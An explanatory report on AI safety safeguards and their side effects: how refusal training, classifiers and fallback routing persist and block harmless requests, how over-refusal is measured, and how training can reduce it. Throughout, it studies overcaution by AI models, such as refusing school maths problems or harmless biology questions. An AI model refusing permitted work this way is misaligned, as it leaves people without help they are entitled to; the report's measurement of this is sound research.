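# Safeguards that outlast the threat: how they degrade AI models, and how to measure, repair and limit them

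## How safeguards work and where their effects persist

In AI development, a safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as help with building a biological weapon. Companies that run language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, train some safeguards into the model and place others around it. Most users never notice them because they ask for nothing dangerous. But a safeguard can go on restricting the model where the threat that justified it is absent or over, which is called persistence. For example, a student might be refused an answer to an ordinary biology question, or a programmer might still be getting answers from a weaker model half an hour after a message triggered a filter. Each case has to be tested to see whether persistence is a fault, because a broad or lasting safeguard is sometimes the right one.

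### What the main safeguards change

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights and its context. The weights are learned numbers that determine how the model generates outputs (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). They stay the same in every conversation until someone trains the model again. The context is the text the model reads before it produces its next words. It includes the user's message, the earlier messages, and often files, search results or stored notes that the user never typed.

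Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy example to show how this differs from putting text in the model's context. If the context contains the numbers 1 to 63, the model gives 64 a very high probability of coming next. A model fine-tuned on the same list won't give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, though it will pick up the counting pattern if the list continues. In the paper's notation, a context C gives P(X|C), the probability of a text X once the model has read C, while fine-tuning changes P(X), the probability of X before the model has read anything. A user can therefore remove the effect of a context by opening a new conversation, but the effect of fine-tuning will remain.

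Refusal training is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, usually with some harmless requests and helpful answers mixed in. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines the training loss as α times the loss on the harmful examples plus (1 − α) times the loss on the harmless ones. A larger α makes the model harder to attack but less dependable on ordinary tasks, partly because the model also learns to refuse in response to innocent wording that happened to appear in the harmful examples.

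Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. The developer assembles a forget set of examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set of examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that current methods have tended to obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods.

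A circuit breaker is also added by fine-tuning, but it targets the model's internal states, the numbers the model computes to produce each word. The training disrupts those states when the model begins to produce harmful content, so that the harmful answer becomes incoherent partway through. A second part of the training is meant to keep the states unchanged on harmless text.

Safety classifiers are automated systems, separate from the main model, that check requests or outputs and can block them without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes smaller AI systems that monitor the company's Claude Fable 5 model and, when one is triggered, send the request to a less capable model, a step called a fallback. Because classifiers are separate, a developer can replace one without retraining the main model, but anyone who has downloaded the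 model's weights can also run it without a classifier.

### Three ways to outlast a threat

"The safeguard outlasted the threat" can describe three different situations, and they call for different evidence.

- Spillover: the safeguard acts on requests that were never harmful. There was no threat to outlast in that conversation, only in the examples or fears that shaped the safeguard.
- Carry-over: somebody did make a harmful request, or one that looked harmful, and the restriction continues after the conversation has moved on.
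- Obsolescence: the conditions that justified the safeguard have changed. Perhaps a more precise classifier now exists, or the developer has checked who the user is, and the old restriction is still in place.

A serious objection to counting these as defects is that the threat may not have ended. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. A person with bad intentions can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so a harmless-looking follow-up does not prove that the danger has passed. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a public document on how they should behave, suggests imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message and choosing the best reply to all of them. On this reasoning, some tasks are so dangerous that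 Claude should decline even if only one asker in a million would misuse the help, so refusing an innocent person may still be correct.

A safeguard is also working as designed when it blocks a harmless question that falls within a deliberate safety margin. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would affect many legitimate users, and narrowed the block in August 2026. The margin still denied those users help, and under the constitution Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. The harm done by safeguards therefore needs measuring even when it is an expected result of their design.

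### Where the restriction resides

The same refusal can come from the model's weights, the conversation, the account or the release policy. The source determines who is affected and what would lift the restriction.

Safeguards that change the weights, such as refusal training, unlearning and circuit breakers, have the widest reach because they affect every user in every conversation. Spillover from this training is in the weights. Obsolescence can be too, because a company that changes its rules still has a model trained under the old ones. Carry-over also requires a record of the flagged request. That record is in the context or in the systems around the model, because the weights of a deployed chat model do not normally change during a conversation.

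Carry-over is easiest to see within a conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that after a fallback, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation. The user can switch back manually, but the safeguard may fire again if the original request is still in the conversation. Editing that message often helps. The checks cover everything the model reads, so a web page or an attached file can also cause a block.

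Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes "sticky routing" for requests that software developers send through a programming interface (an API). Once a conversation has fallen back to the weaker model, later requests in it that allow a fallback go straight to that model for about an hour. The stated reason is to avoid paying for an attempt on the stronger model "that would predictably be declined again". That prediction is sensible while the flagged text is still in the conversation, but less reliable for a new question that the stronger model might have answered.

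The model's own judgement can also make caution carry over within a conversation. If a user asks how to whittle a knife and adds that it is for killing a relative, the constitution permits Claude to be "more wary for the remainder of the interaction", even if the user then claims to be joking or changes the subject. This persistence is intended and hard to object to.

A restriction on an account still applies when the user starts a new conversation. In June 2026 OpenAI described extra automated checks for certain GPT-5.6 models. If an account had recently sent many requests that looked risky in biology or cybersecurity, these checks could temporarily apply to every request from that account, whatever the subject. New risky-looking activity extended the period. By late July OpenAI's revised help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentioned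 account-level checks, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had stopped using them.

OpenAI's *safety checks* guide for developers describes a harsher rule. Each safety identifier is a code that identifies which of a developer's users sent a request. After a high-confidence violation, OpenAI may refuse all future GPT-5 requests under that identifier. The company cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so the block has no end date.

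The release policy is the set of decisions about which model the public gets, with which safeguards, and who qualifies for looser ones. It affects people who have never sent a suspicious message. Spillover from the policy can be deliberate, as in the Fable 5 launch, and the policy becomes obsolete if nobody revisits that choice. This can happen unevenly across services. Anthropic's narrower biology classifier reached its own apps and platform on August 6, 2026, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. For a time, the same question to the same model could fall under the new boundary on one service and the old boundary on another.

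### A three-part test

A claim of harmful persistence needs three findings:

1. The threat is absent.
2. The restriction is still active.
3. Performance is worse than in a matched case without the safeguard.

If the threat is present, the safeguard is working as intended. If no restriction is active, the bad answer has another cause, often that the model lacked the relevant knowledge. The matched case is the same question with everything else equal and only the safeguard removed. People often skip this comparison, but without it, a complaint that "the model got worse" compares two different situations. Performance includes speed and completeness as well as correctness.

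Take a plainly harmless question: why do antibiotics not cure flu? Suppose that someone asks it in each of the four situations below.

| Situation | Threat absent? | Restriction active? | Worse than the matched case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: a new conversation with a model that has just had refusal training and declines | Yes | Yes, if it declines with no classifier running | Yes, if the same model answered before the training |
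| Conversation: a request about growing a virus has already caused a fallback | Uncertain | Yes, the weaker model is still answering | Probably not, since the weaker model can explain this too |
| Account: a new conversation the next day, from an account under extra checks | Uncertain | Yes, the check runs on every request | In speed, if an unflagged account gets the same answer sooner |
| Release policy: a first-time user of an app with no fallback, on a model that blocks nearly all biology | Yes for this user, no for the public at large | Yes, the classifier blocks the request | Yes, the user gets no answer |

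The refusal-trained model clearly fails, and its failure is hard to defend. The third finding is missing in the conversation case. Fallback was designed to do roughly this, and a harder question, such as one about unusual blood results, might well bring out a difference that doesn't show up with the flu question. The account case shows a real but small harm, which has to be weighed against a threat that nobody can rule out from one message.

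Whether the release-policy case passes the test depends on whose threat counts. For the individual user, all three findings hold. For the company, the relevant threat comes from all users together, and it remains because the classifier is still too crude to tell them apart. Both sides can accept that the restriction is active and has drawbacks but disagree on the first finding, whether the threat has passed. The test doesn't settle this disagreement, which then comes down to how soon a more precise classifier could replace the crude one.

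### Ability lost and ability withheld

The third finding, worse performance, can mean either that a model declines to do something it can still do or that it is no longer able to do it.

Over-refusal is a form of withheld ability in which a model declines a request that its own rules allow. In an extreme case, Xue and colleagues took a version of Meta's Llama 3 model that had lost its original safeguards and gave it refusal training with a general-purpose set of harmless examples mixed in. The model refused none of the school mathematics problems in a standard test before the training and 95.75% of them afterwards. A test that counted only correct answers would have recorded a collapse in arithmetic, but the researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases of apology and did not establish whether the model could still solve the problems.

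Alignment tax is the general ability a model loses through safety or preference training. Askell and colleagues (2021) described the worry that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones, and tested it with a long prompt of example conversations. With the prompt, their smaller models wrote worse code, while the two largest did somewhat better. Work on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often uses the term "safety tax". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a sacrifice of general performance that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause. A definition should not assume that the loss is inevitable, but the 2021 result does not refute the claim, because a prompt is a much gentler intervention than fine-tuning.

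Catastrophic forgetting is the broader phenomenon: a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new, whatever the new material is. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, treat the alignment tax as one form of it and measure it as

F = C(reference model) − C(aligned model),

where C is the average score over a set of general-ability tests. A positive F means that the training did damage. There is a catch, though. If the tests mark a refusal as a wrong answer, F adds withheld ability to lost ability and reports the sum as forgetting.

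Researchers have not settled on how to use these terms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes forgetting as knowledge destroyed and the alignment tax as knowledge suppressed, and lists over-refusal among the symptoms of the tax. Grouping over-refusal with lost capability is a problem because the two can change separately. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training left three models 0.9 to 3.0 points lower on a broad knowledge exam than the standard form did, while over-refusal stayed at about 1% or below. Measuring only refusals would have missed the lower scores. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) notes that over-refusal tends to grow as models become safer, but the training method it proposes raised over-refusal slightly in one model and left it unchanged or slightly lower in the others.

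Even a true loss may be partly reversible. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new ones. Its recall of one group of old facts collapsed, then partly returned, although those facts never reappeared in the training. The fine-tuning had shifted the model's internal representations of the old facts in a common direction, which hid the facts without erasing them. A slower, lasting erosion came later. A single accuracy score therefore cannot distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge. The difference matters for repair because brief training on a few old examples can bring back an ability that is only hidden. These experiments taught the model new facts, not refusals, so they do not show that a safety tax works the same way.

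## Measuring what a safeguard costs

The hardest part of measuring a safeguard's cost is usually finding the matched case. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a baseline that differs from the tested system only in the safeguard.
2. Send both systems the same harmless, borderline and harmful requests, ask each one several times, and report the three groups separately.
3. Test general ability separately, and keep refusals apart from wrong answers.
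4. For every refusal, record which part of the system produced it.
5. Convert the error rates into numbers of interrupted users or tasks.

The right baseline for refusal training is the model just before that training, and for a classifier it is the same weights with the classifier off. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, that model shares its weights with Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. On cybersecurity tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 scored almost the same as Opus 4.8, the older model it falls back to. With the safeguards off, the same weights produced working attacks on known Firefox flaws in 245 of 250 attempts. Someone who saw only Fable's scores would conclude that the model lacked the skill. Outsiders rarely have access to the same model with and without its safeguards, so they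 tend to use an older model as the baseline, which mixes the safeguard's effect with every other difference between the two models.

Each group of requests needs its own score because the overall refusal rate doesn't show what the refusals achieved. On RefusalBench, a public leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 75% of all prompts and xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 46%. Opus 4.6 refused more of the dual-use prompts (100% compared with 82%), but it also refused 33% of the benign ones, compared with 3% for Grok.

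Measurements of general ability can mislead in a similar way. If a model refuses the hard questions, its accuracy on the rest overstates its ability. A fair comparison includes only questions that both systems answered, with the refusals reported alongside the result.

### Which layer refused

A refusal can come from three layers. An input classifier can stop the request before or while the model answers. The model itself can refuse. An output filter can remove an answer after the model has produced it.

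For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) screened six models in August 2026 to find items for an experiment on how one refusal affects the next request. Jordan sent each model 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, once each and always in a new conversation, and used the API's stop reasons and error codes to tell which layer had acted.

For Claude Opus 5, the classifier blocked 794 prompts and the model wrote refusals to another 790, so the classifier accounted for half of the total. The test sets label 517 of the 794 blocked prompts as harmless. Classifier blocks were rare for the other models, with 146 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 38 and 19 for Google's two Gemini models, and none for Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini. Output filters acted only four times in the whole screen.

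The split matters most on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The classifier blocked 17.4% of these prompts for Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounts for about three quarters of the 23.6% total. A developer who saw only the total might retrain the model to refuse less, which could remove 6.2 points at most. But turning off the classifier might remove less than 17.4 points, because the model might refuse some of the blocked prompts anyway.

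Harmful requests show the same effect in reverse. Opus 5 wrote refusals to 59.7% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, the lowest figure of the six. But the classifier blocked another 34.6%, so 94.3% were refused or blocked in total.

Recording the layer takes some care. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, flagging a Fable 5 prompt led to a refusal through the API but an automatic switch to Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own apps. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. An evaluator who didn't search the logs would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

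### Benchmarks of harmless requests

Over-refusal benchmarks collect prompts that look unsafe but aren't. XSTest matches safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes a Llama 2 model that declined because it could not help to harm "any living being, including a Python process". OR-Bench consists of harmless requests that resemble unsafe instructions, and OR-Bench-Hard is its difficult subset. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts chosen to provoke refusals.

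Jordan's screen gives these results for the three:

| Test set | Harmless prompts | Written refusals, lowest to highest of six models | Classifier blocks, Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% to 2.8% | 1.2% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% to 32.8% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% to 45.2% | 13.0% |

Almost all current models get close to the best possible score on XSTest. The models in the table refuse between one and seven prompts, too small a difference to rank them. OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject still separate the models. XSTest remains useful for older and smaller models. Al Hasan and Biswas measured 9.78% for Llama-2-7B and 11.11% for the European model Teuken-7B.

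A high score on the harder sets isn't necessarily a fault. The benchmark's builders decided which requests were harmless, and the model's own rules may forbid some of them. A tester should therefore check a sample of the refused prompts against those rules before counting the refusals as errors.

Testing each prompt only once is also risky. Jordan gave each model the refused prompts four more times, excluding those from the harmful sets. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 15.0% of these prompts received both refusals and answers. With the most permissive treatment of unclear replies, the share rose to between 21.8% and 34.5%. These benchmarks also start a new conversation for every prompt, so they can detect spillover but not carry-over.

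### Does refusing more make a model safer?

Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 models with downloadable weights on four benchmarks, collecting over 7.1 million responses. They measured two rates:

Over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

Harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful prompt)

A high refusal rate on harmless prompts is no evidence that a model is safe. Across the models, the correlation between that rate and the rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts was −0.032, which is practically zero. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and gave unsafe answers to 29.71%. The Indian model Airavata did badly on both measures, at 40.70% and 11.70%, and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%.

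Al Hasan and Biswas's further claim that the two failures are "effectively orthogonal" is too strong. With only 21 models, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to +0.41. More importantly, comparing models from different companies doesn't show what happens when a developer makes one model stricter. A careful developer can beat a careless one on both measures and still face a trade-off between them in its own model.

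Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 compares each model's weights alone, tested through the API, with the same weights plus the system prompt (standing instructions) of its Claude.ai app. The requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages.

| Model | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, Claude.ai | Harmless response to harmful requests, API | Same, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
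| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

The system prompt raised both figures in all four models. For Fable 5.1, it increased protection by 4.86 points and over-refusal by 0.34 points, so there is a trade-off, but the added over-refusal looks small by comparison. The prompt contains more than safety instructions, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate their effect. Fable 5.1 is also no longer the newest of these models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the card for its successor in November.

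Anthropic ran these tests without its production classifiers, so the table measures only the model's written refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones, but it shows this in a chart and gives no rates in the text.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the layer. Anthropic described Opus 5 as having among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, and its 0.09% rate on sensitive but appropriate requests supports that. The same model wrote refusals to 6.2% of OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts were selected for being difficult. That is roughly 70 times the first rate, before counting classifier blocks. Neither rate predicts how often an ordinary user will meet a refusal.

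An average can also hide who pays. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a benchmark about demographic groups, but 16.32% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people. Comparing groups by their total refusals would be unfair if one group appeared more often in toxic prompts, so Al Hasan and Biswas give every group the same mix:

Adjusted refusal rate = Σₜ P(refusal | group, t) × P(t)

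Here t is either harmless or toxic, and P(t) is that type's share of the whole benchmark. The adjustment moved some groups' rates by up to 2.16 points. Comparing refusals between two services or professions requires the same correction, because the mix of requests differs between them.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The easiest way to count refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I can't help with that", much as Xue and colleagues did in the school mathematics test. This method can overcount or undercount refusals. In Jordan's screen, it put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while judges who read the whole reply put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It put Opus 5's rate at 7.0%, against a judged 11.5%, because that model words its refusals conversationally. Phrase-matching therefore made GPT-5 mini look almost five times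 as restrictive as Opus 5, when the real ratio was less than two.

Most recent studies use a second language model as the judge. Jordan used two, both from companies other than the tested model's developer, and counted a reply as a refusal in the screen only when both judges labelled it one. An author then labelled 100 mostly difficult replies by hand. The judges had agreed on 89 of them, and on 81 of those their verdict matched the human label. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges labelled the reply a refusal and the human labelled it an answer.

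Even a small bias of this kind matters when refusals are rare. If a model refuses 0.3% of harmless requests and the judge mistakes 1% of ordinary answers for refusals, the measured rate will be about 1.3%, more than four times the true rate.

Instructions to the judge settle many borderline cases. If someone asks how much lemon juice cures cancer and the model replies that no amount does, Jordan's instructions have the judge count this as an answer, because the person got correct information. Without that rule, a judge could reasonably call it a refusal.

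Unsafe answers are harder to judge than refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judge models, whose over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990 across the tested models, but whose harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.11% of harmful prompts according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. The judges disagreed mostly about partial help and answers that came with warnings. A study can therefore measure over-refusal fairly precisely, while its estimate of how often a safeguard fails can differ tenfold depending on the judge.

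The human check in that audit doesn't resolve the matter. Al Hasan and Biswas report that one of them inspected 50 cases where the judges disagreed, and agreed with the first judge in 47 and the second in 41. Those numbers can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases, because a human label could then match at most one judge's label in each case.

### From error rates to interrupted users

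A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Even a low false positive rate can produce far more wrong blocks than right ones, because harmful requests are so rare. Take an invented service with 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.5%:

999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 harmless requests blocked

If the classifier also catches all 10 harmful requests, only one block in 501 is correct. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%. Stopping ten attempts at a biological weapon might still justify 5,000 interruptions, particularly if the other users get a decent answer from a fallback model. But a developer who describes the classifier as "99.5% accurate on harmless requests" has left out the share of blocks that are correct, which is the number that matters to users.

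Agents multiply the problem. An agent is a model that carries out a long task in many steps, and a classifier may check each one. With a false positive rate f and n independent checks, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For 500 checks at 0.1%:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

So about 39% of harmless tasks are interrupted at least once. Keeping that below 1% would require a false positive rate of about 0.002% per check.

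The assumption of independence is doubtful because false positives tend to cluster by subject. An agent working on a biology paper might trigger the classifier repeatedly, while one fixing a website never does. If false positives cluster, fewer tasks are interrupted than if they were independent, but those tasks are interrupted more often. Evaluators can check for this by running whole tasks and counting the interruptions in each.

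The percentage also depends on what is being counted. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback. If a session included 50 independent checks, each with a 0.1% chance of triggering a fallback, about 95% of sessions would have none. The figure also averages over all subjects, so biologists could have a much worse experience.

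### A small test of Fable 5's classifier

An outside test, the *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, covered the subjects where blocks were most likely. It used Claude Code to send Fable 5 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%). The control model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120.

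| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |

The headline figure counts all 43 blocks as false positives, but according to the method section, the tester expected blocks in virology and computer security. Removing both subjects leaves 32 of 90, or 35.6%. The rate barely changes only because computer security had no blocks, which offset the high rate in virology. Removing virology alone gives 32 of 105, or 30.5%. Whether the virology blocks are errors depends on the standard used. Exam questions on viruses are harmless in themselves, but they fall within the safety margin that Anthropic deliberately chose.

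The bigger weakness is that the overall block rate depends on which subjects the tester chose. It would have been 0% with only mathematics and philosophy, and 100% with only high-school biology. The results by subject are more informative. In high-school biology, the classifier blocked even a question about natural selection in giraffes. It is less certain that the classifier blocks high-school biology more often than virology. It blocked 15 biology questions and 11 virology questions, but if the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten.

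Opus 4.8 is a useful control only because its answers show that the questions and the software worked. The error message on Fable 5 identified each block as a policy decision. Because Opus 4.8 is a different model, the comparison can't show how much the safeguard lowered answer quality. The test also doesn't report whether any answers were correct.

The numbers also predate the narrower biology block of August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the change cut blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work in areas such as virology. That reduction can't be applied to the test's figures, because exam questions are not a sample of what users ask. A repeat would need questions drawn at random from real use, several attempts at each, and Mythos 5 as the baseline. It could also score the fallback model's answers to measure how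 much worse off a blocked student is.

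## Finding and correcting refusals that spread to harmless requests

When a model refuses a harmless request that no classifier blocked, the cause is often the examples that taught it to refuse. Almost every harmful request has harmless parts, and refusal training doesn't identify which parts made the request harmful. A developer can find the harmless parts that now trigger refusals and train the model to answer harmless requests that contain them, though this can also weaken refusals that should stay.

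### How harmless wording becomes a trigger

Xue and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to break into a locked office filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents. Removing the break-in and the theft leaves an ordinary question about getting documents out of a filing cabinet. They call this harmless remainder a refusal trigger.

Refusal training lowers a loss, a number that falls as the model gives the desired replies a higher probability. Written out, the weighted loss in their set-up is:

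L = α × Σ loss(refusal | harmful request) + (1 − α) × Σ loss(helpful answer | harmless request)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Refusal spreads in four steps:

1. The training set pairs the filing-cabinet request with a refusal.
2. To lower the first term, training makes a refusal more probable after that text. "Steal" and "filing cabinet" both come before the refusal, so the model can link it to either.
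3. The second term should break the link to harmless words, but it works best on wording close to the harmless examples. A general set of everyday instructions may contain nothing about office documents.
4. A user asks an innocent question about a filing cabinet, and the model refuses.

To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request to keep only those. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the rewrite, they tried again. They then had it paraphrase each resulting trigger at three levels of looseness. In the example, the trigger asks how to get the documents "legally and securely". The loosest paraphrase drops the filing cabinet and asks only how to obtain documents safely from an office.

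The table shows how often the Llama 3 model without its original safeguards refused these requests.

| Harmless requests | Before training | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted triggers | 3.63% | 71.37% | 100% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.23% | 70.56% | 100% |
| One element dropped | 3.21% | 64.26% | 99.60% |
| Loosest paraphrases | 2.01% | 45.38% | 96.39% |

The α = 0.2 column is better evidence for the trigger account than the more dramatic figures for α = 1. At α = 1, the second term disappears, so the model trained only on refusals and might well refuse almost anything. At α = 0.2, the model also trained on helpful answers, and its refusal rate still fell, as the account predicts, from 71% to 45% as the wording moved away from the harmful examples.

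### Matched harmless examples

If the problem is that the harmless examples don't resemble the triggers, the obvious remedy is to train on the triggers, paired with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general set of everyday instructions.

| Test on the Llama 3 model | Before training | 22,000 general examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
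| GSM8K (school maths), refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| SQL-1K (database queries), refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Koala (everyday requests), refused | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| OR-Bench-Hard, refused | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| SorryBench (harmful requests), attack success | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

The maths result is striking because the matched examples came from harmful requests rather than arithmetic. But the repair is incomplete, since the corrected model still refused more than half of OR-Bench-Hard. None of the paper's figures for this kind of training show refusals below their original level, although its text says they fell below it.

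The correction also weakened protection. Attack success on SorryBench rose from 1.36% to 7.95%, or from about 6 to about 35 of some 450 harmful requests. That rate is still far lower than the untrained model's, but a developer trying to prevent help with weapons might reasonably reject the trade-off.

Looser paraphrases change the balance between refusals and attack success. With training examples made from the second-level paraphrases, the model refused 54.56% of Koala requests and 3.46% of attacks succeeded. With the loosest paraphrases, both rates rose, to 60.34% and 4.23%, so loosening the paraphrases doesn't simply trade one rate for the other.

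These numbers may not carry over to commercial models. The tested models were small, with 7 or 8 billion weights, and this one had no safeguards left when training began. The paper also doesn't state which α it used for the comparison. The results depend on the training method too. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies instead of supplying them, the model trained with Alpaca refused no maths problems but still refused 98.48% of OR-Bench-Hard. The matched examples lowered that to 57.09%.

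The scoring was also crude because it relied on a search for stock refusal phrases. It counted a rambling, useless reply to a harmful request as a successful attack, and an unusually worded refusal of a harmless request as help.

### Why training on one request moves another

Trigger tests show where refusals spread but don't explain why a change made for one request should affect another. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, answer this with learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. If the model trains on a prompt x with reply y, the effect on a different prompt x′ is roughly

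change in P(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how similarly the model's weights affect the first word of its replies to x and x′. All prompts share the same weights, so an update can't change the reply to x alone. When K is large, an update that makes a refusal more likely on x also makes one more likely on x′. Lu and colleagues look only at the first word because the rest of the reply largely follows from it. The full formula also includes how far the current prediction is from the desired one, so the updates shrink once the model refuses x reliably.

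They measured K on 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that look harmful, and 25 ordinary prompts. K between the harmful prompts and the harmless ones that look harmful was high throughout refusal training. In one small model, the probability of refusing a question about cutting jobs at a company rose and fell with the probability of refusing a question about "terminating people I don't like". The probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form also reached about 10% partway through training, even though the training set contained 20,000 ordinary examples and only 1,000 refusals. In two larger models, the probability of refusing the hurricane question barely changed.

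Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found supporting evidence in the gradients of Llama-2-7B-Chat. A gradient records how the loss on one example would respond to a small change in each weight. For a harmless request that looks risky, they define the model's preference for refusing as

m = log P(refusal | request) − log P(helpful answer | request)

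A small training step on harmful examples changes this preference by approximately

η × (g_refusal − g_helpful) · g_harmful

Here η is the step size, g_refusal and g_helpful are the gradients from pairing the risky-looking but harmless request with a refusal and with a helpful answer, and g_harmful is the gradient from the harmful examples. The dot product grows as two gradients align. Chen and colleagues found that g_harmful was more similar to g_refusal than to g_helpful, so m tends to grow even if the training set never pairs the harmless request with a refusal. The gradients of the harmful examples also resembled one another, so their effects add up, while the gradients of harmless examples were scattered.

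Lu and colleagues add a short stage, called contrastive refinement, before ordinary refusal training. It uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless lookalikes to train a middle layer of the model to give the two groups dissimilar internal states, while the layers above stay frozen. Because this lowers K, refusal training should then spill over less to harmless requests.

Llama-3-8B answered 85% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, up from 59%, while its rate of safe replies to harmful prompts fell from 93% to 91%. Qwen2.5-7B answered 71%, up from 34%, and its rate of safe replies fell from 95% to 94%. Both models also answered more XSTest prompts (93%), but this is weaker evidence because the 250 lookalikes came from XSTest. Llama-3-8B's scores on two tests of science knowledge also fell, from 56% to 51% on ARC-Challenge and from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA.

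Chen and colleagues retested contrastive refinement on models that already had refusal training, and compared it with plain fine-tuning on 500 examples: 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 that looked risky but were harmless. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, refinement raised the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts the model answered from 26% to 73%, but lowered its score on the broad MMLU exam from 46.8% to 44.1%. Plain fine-tuning reached 66% with no loss on MMLU. Their own method removes the shared refusal directions from the gradients of the risky-looking examples and separates the internal states. It reached 77%, also with no loss on MMLU.

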